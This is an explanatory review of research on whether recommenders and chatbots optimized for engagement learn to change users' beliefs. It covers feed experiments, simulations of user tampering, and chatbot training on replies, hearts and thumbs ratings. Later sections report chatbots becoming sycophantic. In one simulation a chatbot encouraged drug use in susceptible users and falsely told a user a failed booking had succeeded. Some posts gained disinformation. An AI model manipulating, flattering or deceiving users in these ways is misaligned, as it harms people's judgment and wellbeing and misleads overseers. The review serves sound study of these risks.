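But Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and X can change its ranking without notice. They tested the algorithm X was running that summer, which may have included adjustments unrelated to predicted engagement. The experiment had no version of the algorithm without any such adjustments.

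There is also some evidence that X's ranking doesn't maximize the time people spend on the platform. In the six-month experiment, the alternative rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, as one would expect if those companies had already tuned their feeds to hold attention. On X, they increased it by 0.32 minutes a day. X may have been pursuing a different kind of engagement, or something other than engagement, or it may have tuned its system badly. In any case, the 0.12 SD shift is an effect of X's 2023 algorithm, and it is unknown how much of it came from the engagement target.

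Researchers can isolate that target by building the ranking themselves. William Brady and colleagues did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets users install custom feeds (Kellogg Insight, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, 2026). For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 people to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by engagement, using strategies similar to those of the large platforms. The second reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies, and the third was chronological.

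After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also judged their network less accurately, overestimating how much it disliked the other political side. And they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic language than it was. Brady suspects this is because toxic posts often attract objections, which make people think everyone disapproves.

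These are beliefs about what other people think, and changing them is different from changing someone's own politics. Still, this study is better evidence than the X experiment that ranking by engagement can itself alter beliefs, because the researchers wrote the algorithm, knew what was in it, and had no reason to want participants to misjudge their neighbors. Hardly any participants engaged with toxic or highly partisan posts, but a small number of very active users did, and their activity determined what the algorithm showed everyone else.

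## Could a system rewarded for engagement learn to change beliefs?

The engagement-based feed on Bluesky changed what people believed about their neighbors, although nobody had designed it to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that a system trained to maximize clicks will learn to change people, because changed people click more. Belief change would then be part of how the system gets clicks. In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) quoted the claim from Russell's book *Human Compatible* and asked whether anyone had evidence for it.

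### Russell's argument and a simpler explanation

Russell argues that, to get clicks, it is better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to find out what each user likes and show them that. The system can then show items the user is very likely to click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so this strategy would push users toward the extremes. In *What is AI?*, a 2022 World Economic Forum interview, he describes a chain of content that gradually makes someone more susceptible to later recommendations. Each nudge may be small, but a user can receive hundreds a day.

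The system gains from changing a user only if that user becomes more likely to click on the best item it can offer. Making the user more predictable isn't enough, since a user who ignores everything is also predictable.

In the interview, Russell bases the claim on mathematical models and acknowledges that outsiders can't access the company data needed to check it. zdgroff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubts that current ones do, because people are hard to change. The gain from changing them would therefore be tiny compared with the random variation in clicks and the gain from serving the tastes they already have.

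The commenter reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a click-maximizing system shows it to them. They may become more extreme as a result and click on more of it, but this is a by-product, because the system would have shown them the same content even if the content didn't affect them.

One person's viewing history usually doesn't show whether a recommendation system has learned to change beliefs. The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) is about Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout. In late 2014, YouTube recommended him a self-help video by a talk show host who also campaigned against feminism. Two years later, Cain was watching mostly far-right channels and had more than doubled his viewing in a year, to nearly 4,000 videos. The system may have learned that such videos turn people like Cain into heavier viewers, or it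 may only have predicted, one video at a time, what he would watch next.

### A user with two states

Suppose a moderate user clicks on mild political items with probability 0.30 and on extreme ones with probability 0.20. Each extreme item has a 10% chance of permanently changing the user into someone who clicks on extreme items with probability 0.50 and on mild ones with a lower probability. The system can detect whether the user has changed, and it receives one point of reward per click.

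A one-step chooser always picks the item most likely to get an immediate click. For a moderate user, this is the mild item, so the chooser never shows an extreme item and never changes anyone.

A planner also counts later clicks, but gives them less weight the further off they are. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a click on the next item counts γ times as much as a click now, a click on the one after that counts γ² times as much, and so on. All future items together count γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the current one.

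Showing a moderate user an extreme item costs the planner 0.10 expected clicks now (0.30 − 0.20). In return, there is a 10% chance of gaining 0.20 expected clicks on every later item (0.50 − 0.30). The extreme item is the better choice if

0.10 × 0.20 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.10

This simplifies to γ/(1 − γ) > 5, or γ > 5/6. The planner shows extreme items only if all future items together count more than five times as much as the present one. If the first extreme item leaves the user unchanged, the planner faces the same choice again, so it keeps showing extreme items until the user changes.

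The total expected reward is 0.30/(1 − γ) for showing only mild items and (0.20 − 0.15γ)/[(1 − γ)(1 − 0.9γ)] for showing only extreme ones:

| Discount factor | Only mild items | Only extreme items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step chooser) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 5/6 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 3.42 |
| 0.99 | 30.0 | 47.2 |

Suppose that moderate users click on extreme items with probability 0.35 instead of 0.20. The one-step chooser now shows extreme items too, because 0.35 is more than 0.30. After 10 items, 65% of its moderate users have changed (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and after 22 items about 90% have. Their click rate climbs toward 50%. Planners with any discount factor make the same choices, so an observer couldn't tell from the recommendations or their effects on users which kind of system was running.

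Zuckerberg's claim that borderline posts get more engagement fits the version of the example with 0.35, but YouTube reports no such pattern. Where Zuckerberg's description holds, the simpler explanation is enough, and a company could make its users more extreme without any planning.

The planner moves people toward the extreme only because the example assigns more clicks to that state. If users whose beliefs had changed clicked on mild items half the time, rather than extreme ones, the planner would make people more moderate. An engagement objective doesn't specify a target belief, so any persuasion the system learns is a means to more engagement, and the belief that produces the most engagement may differ from one user to the next. In 2018, YouTube started recommending to Cain left-wing creators who had copied the combative style of right-wing ones. Cain kept watching and later renounced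 the far right.

### What would tell the explanations apart

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase engagement in the long run, and they propose an exact test for it. The test compares the real system with the same system trained in a hypothetical world where recommendations have no effect on what users later prefer. If the two make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system is exploiting user tampering.

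In the two-state example, the 10% chance is zero in the imaginary world. There, a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 and a click probability of 0.20 would switch from extreme items to mild ones, so it had been exploiting its influence. With a click probability of 0.35, it would keep showing extreme items, so the change in users had been a by-product.

This test only compares recommendations, so it also avoids an argument about intentions. Training can favor a strategy that changes people even if, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects, recommender systems don't deliberately make plans.

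Nobody can make real users immune to influence, so an experiment with them has to approximate the test. reallyeli suggested offering a system two items, one that many people will click and one that fewer will click but that polarizes those who do. A system that picks the second gives up immediate clicks. It might do so because of the polarization, but systems also show less popular items to learn about a user's tastes or to keep the feed from becoming dull.

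zdgroff suggested giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. As reallyeli pointed out, this wouldn't reveal why the algorithm chose its content. Both explanations allow for users to change.

A more informative experiment would randomly assign people to a planner or a one-step chooser trained on the same signal, and survey their beliefs afterwards. Any extra belief change among the planner's users would be due to planning. To show that this change increases the planner's reward, researchers would also need to find that the items that caused it were less likely to be clicked immediately, and that the people whose beliefs changed clicked more later.

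Changes in information complicate the result. zdgroff notes that someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos even if their preferences haven't changed. This is a good objection to a claim about preferences but a weaker one to a claim about beliefs, since new information is one of the main ways beliefs change.

### What a system needs in order to learn this

A system can learn to change beliefs for the sake of engagement only under several conditions:

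- The training or selection process has to reward clicks that come long after a recommendation.
- Users' beliefs have to be movable, and moving them has to lead to more engagement.
- The system needs content that can move them. A recommender can only choose among items that other people have made.
- The data have to be good enough to trace later clicks back to an earlier item.

Small effects make the first and last conditions much harder to meet. If an extreme item has a 0.1% chance of changing a moderate user, instead of 10%, then by the same calculation the future has to count 500 times as much as the present, which means a discount factor above 0.998.

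The amount of data needed grows even faster. When the chance is 10%, a single extreme item raises the average click rate on a later item from 30% to 32%, assuming the system then shows each person whatever suits them best. To detect this 80% of the time from one later item per person, a company would need about 8,400 people who saw the extreme item and 8,400 who didn't. When the chance is 0.1%, it would need about 82 million in each group. Following each person over many later items would reduce these numbers, but they would also see thousands of other recommendations, each with its own possible effects.

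Engineers face this problem even when they only want to predict return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes data on return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. Only about 4% of the low-engagement users it examined became more active and stayed that way. Several simple signals that seemed to predict lasting engagement were associated with less of it once the analysis accounted for how much content people had seen.

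These difficulties support zdgroff's doubts about current systems. They don't rule out a system learning to change beliefs, since it could pool small effects across many similar items and users without having to identify each video's effect separately.

### Planning systems and simulated users

Several research groups have trained recommenders on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users whose preferences lay in one region of the circle chose less randomly than others, which made them easier to satisfy. All users tended to drift toward preferences that their feeds could satisfy.

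Carroll and colleagues trained a one-step system and a long-horizon system to maximize engagement. The long-horizon system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time.

| System | Engagement | Value of the chosen items by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
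| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system drove users into one region of the circle and got 31% more engagement than the one-step system. The items users eventually chose had slightly negative value under their original preferences. The one-step system also moved users toward that region, though less strongly. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to where they had started, but the long-horizon system lost its advantage over the one-step system. The additional engagement seems to have depended on changing users' preferences, at least in this simulation.

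Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they warn that a system in a real setting may not do so. They add that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured."

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommended political news. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own. They based this assumption on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

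The system learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing the user's reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. For the rest of the session, it showed left-wing articles, which the user had become more likely to click. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists didn't respond to opposing articles in this way, and the system showed them what they already liked.

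The second phase would distinguish Russell's explanation from the simpler one, because the system gives up immediate clicks to change the user. If clicks reflect beliefs, this phase also strengthens users' beliefs, since left-wing users moved further left and right-wing users further right.

However, the strategy earned little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had drawn the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, since the system repeatedly learned to polarize its users when a safer strategy would have done about as well. But the small difference also means that a company would lose little by preventing tampering, even in an environment designed to reward it.

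Shah considers armchair theories about technologies used by billions of people only slightly better than random guessing. The simulations only partly answer that criticism. They show that standard training methods can find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but the researchers built one into the simulations. The simulated users also don't hold beliefs in the ordinary sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences," "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, and in their simulation all three are click probabilities. A real person can become more likely to click on something without any change in belief.

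### How a one-step system can acquire a long horizon

Training a system only on immediate clicks can fail to prevent planning, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, and revealed to a system if the system would learn that behavior given enough training. An incentive to change users can be present but hidden from a system that never observes the later results of its actions.

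The researchers tested this with a game in which cooperating loses the system half a point immediately but adds a full point to the next round. A system trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary training methods produced systems that almost never did. The researchers then added a selection step, training many copies of the system in parallel and periodically replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, even though each was still trained only on its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better in later rounds, so selection kept them.

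The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. The outer loop made the system's predictions of clicks more accurate, but also led to larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service. These additional changes appeared only in systems whose predictions were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't use their influence on users to improve their predictions. Rotating the copies among different groups of users, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

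Part of the gain in accuracy came from losing users who were hard to predict. A real platform's audience could become more predictable this way without anyone changing their mind, so predictability alone is poor evidence for Russell's argument.

Companies also run an outer loop when they test new ranking formulas for weeks or months and keep the ones that increase retention. This could favor a one-step formula that happens to change users in a profitable way. The selection is weaker than in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, because product teams compare far fewer versions and often choose them for other reasons. Still, a system may have a long horizon even if its ranking formula contains only immediate clicks.

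### Recommenders that already plan ahead

Most recommenders are closer to the one-step chooser. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google and YouTube, says that most practical systems estimate immediate engagement and ignore how recommendations affect behavior over the long term. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that companies often optimize recommenders for short-term measures. But several large services have used longer horizons.

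YouTube is the best-known case. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning method for choosing among millions of items. The New York Times reports that Google's researchers turned to reinforcement learning because the previous system kept recommending similar videos until users got bored. Minmin Chen, one of the researchers, said in a February 2019 talk that the new system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had increased views across the site by nearly 1%.

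Chen also said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." In reinforcement learning, a "state" is the system's description of its situation, which for a recommender is usually the user's recent history. Someone who has started watching cooking videos as well as football is in a different state, even if their beliefs haven't changed. Chen's remark therefore sounds like Russell's argument but need not be about beliefs. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning, but disputed Chen's ranking of the launch and said the purpose was to correct a bias toward popular videos.

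Chen's description also suggests that this system launched after early 2017. If so, it did not contribute to Cain's political conversion, which was complete by November 2016.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube's live tests changed watch time by less than 1%. Each test replaced one component of the recommender, and each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

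Other services have optimized for longer-term outcomes. The Chinese video app Kuaishou trains its recommender directly on retention. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) report that the method is used throughout the app and has consistently increased retention and the number of daily users. They also acknowledge that it is hard to attribute a return visit to any particular video.

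Spotify handles that problem by narrowing what its system has to learn. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender that serves hundreds of millions of listeners and takes account of listening over months. One model predicts whether a person will try a podcast, and another predicts on how many of the next 60 days they will return to it. In offline experiments, this design needed as little as 1/120,000 of the data that a general-purpose method would need.

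The figure suggests how far a general-purpose system may be from discovering subtle long-term effects on its own. Spotify's design also limits what the system can learn, since a change in a listener's opinions affects its predictions only if it changes how often the person returns to that podcast. The system is designed to change people's behavior by creating lasting listening habits. Months of listening to the same host might also change their beliefs, as an unplanned side effect.

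A system trained with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily maximize long-term reward. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that some recent systems, such as OneRec, use reinforcement learning mainly to match the predictions of an existing ranking model. Their own music recommender does maximize reward across a listening session, with a discount factor of 0.9. That would be high enough to favor extreme items in the two-state example, but Matveev and colleagues tested the system only on recorded data and simulated responses.

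### Recent tests on real users

*RecoMind* (2025) comes closest to the experiment that would separate the two explanations. It reports a live test of two recommenders, one that chose the item a user was most likely to save immediately and one that used reinforcement learning to maximize reward over the whole session. People with the reinforcement learning system watched 8.85% more videos and had 15.81% more views lasting at least 10 seconds.

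Planning can therefore increase engagement substantially, but these results don't show how. A system could keep people watching without changing them by offering better variety or learning their tastes faster. The reported outcomes are all recorded actions, so they don't measure beliefs. The planning also covered a single session, whereas Russell's argument involves nudging people over days or longer.

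*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers could easily mistake a change in the system for a change in people. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content to a randomly chosen group of users, and engagement in that group stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that this happened because the recommender had learned from the users' clicks during the campaign and kept adjusting their feeds afterwards, not because the campaign had persuaded them.

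In a test of Russell's argument, users may start clicking on more extreme items only because the feed has learned more about them. To check, researchers could give everyone a copy of the recommender with no record of the test period and see whether the groups still choose differently. They would also need to ask people what they believe, since a lasting difference in clicks could be a habit.

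## What do chatbots learn from replies, reactions and retention?

Unlike a recommender, a chatbot writes its own content and can adapt each message to the user, so training on engagement has more to adjust. Chai Research and Meta have each published a detailed account of optimizing a chatbot for signals from real users. OpenAI has described a related case, in which users' approval probably helped make ChatGPT sycophantic.

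### Chai rewards replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. It already had millions of daily users when Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how the company made its chatbot more engaging. The language model, GPT-J, is tiny by today's standards, but the method is easy to follow:

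1. The company trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland.
2. It labeled past replies automatically. In the simplest version, a reply was good if the user wrote anything back and bad if the conversation ended there. A later version required two more messages from the user.
3. It trained a small reward model to predict the label from the recent conversation and the reply.
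4. When a user wrote a message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

The labels did not change GPT-J, because the reward model only chose among replies GPT-J generated. This is the "best of n" selection from the earlier formula, which roughly fits the gains. Compared with four candidates, eight made conversations about 7% longer and 16 made them about 14% longer. The best of 4, 8 and 16 random draws is on average 1.03, 1.42 and 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the formula also predicts that going from four to 16 adds nearly twice as much as going from four to eight.

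Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times the size added about 5. The largest reported gain was 70%.

Irvine and colleagues then compared several labels in a 30-day experiment on new users. One label used the app's retry button, which people press to get a different reply. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

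| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. One plausible reason is that people also keep writing when a reply confuses or annoys them, but are then less likely to return. The retention figures are uncertain by about 4.5 points each, so the order of the first two rows is likely but not certain.

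Star ratings were a poor training signal. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length, while one that predicted only whether a message would avoid a one-star rating lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure beliefs, so the study can't show whether the longer conversations changed anyone's mind.

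### Meta rewards hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the chatbot to get more hearts.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of a person's first-day messages that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a comparison between people, like the ones that misled Pandora, so it doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people more likely to return.

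The company trained a reward model on a million past replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. To test it, Han and colleagues scored 10 versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, and compared the predicted changes with those measured when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but the confidence interval is 0.80 to 0.99, whereas the same calculation for five political ads gave an interval too wide to be useful.

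Retention may be harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model, as can signals that don't depend on particular replies.

Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot based on its Llama 3 model. It rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, but gave predicted hearts a different weight in each. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

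| | No weight on hearts | Moderate (0.1) | Strong (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 additional hearts per million messages. The helpfulness score fell by 16%.

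The most visible change was a cheerier tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The strongest version also began ending conversations for no reason, with sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" One user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time.

The farewells come from the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

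Chai's label favored replies that kept a conversation going, while Meta's favored replies that wrapped it up, so the two systems learned nearly opposite behaviors from signals that both count as engagement. The difference also matters for influence, because a chatbot that keeps trying to end the conversation has less time to persuade the user.

Han and colleagues didn't measure beliefs either. Users gave some hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style.

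### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

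The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

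OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive reaction from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. A model that has learned to please people should do well on all three.

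OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement that week, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. YouTube and Facebook responded to their own problems in much the same way. But people may also be satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always takes their side.

Neither statement separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. Both describe what the model wrote and include no data on what its users came to believe. To measure that, researchers have to give people flattering chatbots and ask them what they believe afterward.

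### Agreement makes people surer

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version prompted to validate their views, some with one prompted to question them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

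Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with the control conversation, the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These effects are small, and people answered right after the conversation, so the effects may not last.

People nevertheless preferred the agreeable chatbot and chose it when they had the option. They also considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. So a company that trains on approval would select against the chatbot that moves people away from their starting views. This would probably strengthen people's beliefs on both sides of an issue.

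In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts by having some chatbots argue using one-sided information and others simply agree or disagree. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. People's enjoyment came mainly from validation.

Engagement probably reflects enjoyment, so a chatbot trained on it could learn to praise people without learning to supply the one-sided facts that strengthen their beliefs. Meta's chatbot seems to be an example, since it became bubblier rather than more argumentative. But when someone asks for evidence, the most pleasing answer may well be evidence for their own side, and rewarding approval would then also strengthen their beliefs.

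*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why one-sided evidence is so persuasive even to someone who reasons well. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person is trying to find the rule behind sequences of numbers. The person guesses "even numbers that go up by two," but the real rule is "any numbers that go up." At first both seem equally likely, and a fifth of all sequences that fit the real rule also fit the guess.

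If the chatbot offers only sequences that fit the guess, such as 4, 6, 8, the person's confidence in it should rise from 50% to 83% after one example:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

After a second example, it should be 96%. The person does the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumes the examples were chosen at random. A random example would have disproved the guess four times out of five.

When the researchers tried a task of this kind with real people, confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. Its effects were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. By contrast, Rathje and colleagues found that GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views on political topics. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but ordinary chatbots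 may be more likely to give both sides of gun control than of a number puzzle.

### Agreement in personal disputes

People also ask chatbots to judge their personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

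In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other disapproved. People who talked with the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends, and their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again was 13% higher.

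The belief that changed was about the user's own conduct, and users already held it at least partly before the chat. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point difference could reflect flattery strengthening the belief, disapproval weakening it, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also asked their questions immediately after the chat, and an intention to return is weaker evidence than an actual return.

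*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a newer paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, addresses some of these gaps with five experiments on 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and two of the experiments also included one that argued back. The agreeable chatbot gave people emotional support right away, but over time it made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less rewarding.

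People don't ask chatbots to make their friends seem tiresome, so this effect is unintended. It could also keep people coming back to the chatbot, in which case training on retention would reward it. But in all of these experiments, the chatbots agreed with people either because researchers had instructed them to or because they did so by default. The experiments show what happens if training on engagement makes chatbots agree with people, but they don't measure how often it does.

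### Delusions and lawsuits

Cheng and colleagues cite reports of far more serious cases, in which sycophantic chatbots were linked to delusions, self-harm and suicide, including coverage of a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's death. Claims in such lawsuits are allegations. A reader can see from a conversation log that a chatbot encouraged a false belief, but not what the person would have believed or done without the chatbot. Even if a court finds that the chatbot caused harm, that doesn't establish that it wrote what it did because it was rewarded for engagement.

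In theory, such spirals don't require a vulnerable user. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can end up deluded after talking with a sycophantic chatbot. The person suggests a hunch, such as a secret pattern in stock prices, and the chatbot affirms it. The person becomes more confident and returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms.

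This works much like the number puzzle, except that the user's guess grows along the way. It shows that a spiral can happen without illness or gullibility, but not how often one happens among real people, who also talk to friends, check facts and get bored.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

Deliberately training a chatbot on the approval of vulnerable people would be unethical, so researchers have simulated it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with users played by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

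| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| The user wants a ticket, but the booking system fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
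| The user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first and last situations, the chatbot reinforced what users already wanted or believed. The other two are closer to persuasion. An undecided user became more likely to do the harmful thing, and the chatbot told a user whose booking had failed that it had worked. So approval can favor agreeing with users, but it can also favor changing their minds when the new belief leads to a better rating.

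In these experiments, every simulated user was open to manipulation. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the first situation respond badly to harmful encouragement, and gave the rest background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. It still did so when the susceptible users' descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

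A company could easily miss this, because if 2% of users switched from always disapproving to always approving, the overall approval rate would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, since they don't include prompts resembling those from the users the chatbot had learned to treat differently.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to spot.

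The study's main weakness is its simulated users. As with the simulated recommenders, the researchers built in the vulnerability that the system exploited, so the results provide little evidence about how many real people would reward the same behavior. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-ups are unrealistic, particularly the one in which harmful behavior leads to better ratings. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, because the chatbot can learn to target them.

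Russell argues that planning over a long horizon encourages manipulation. Most of the training in these experiments looked only one or two messages ahead, and that was enough to produce manipulation. Exploratory runs that looked up to 10 steps ahead didn't produce much more harmful behavior, but Williams and colleagues attribute that to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

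### Posts written for simulated audiences

The same approach can train a model to write social media posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write pairs of posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini then played 20 different people, who each explained their reactions and chose the post they preferred. The researchers trained each model on its winning posts and, in a second version, on the audience's comments as well. They did the same with sales pitches and election messages.

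With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share that GPT-4o judged to contain disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. Llama's posts won 52.4% of the time, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

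Disinformation rose for both models in the election task, where a simulated audience chose between candidates' messages. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9-point gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the vote gain is Llama's and the disinformation increase is Qwen's. Qwen gained only 2.4 points with that training method. Llama's disinformation rose by 26%, from 5.1% to 6.4% of messages.

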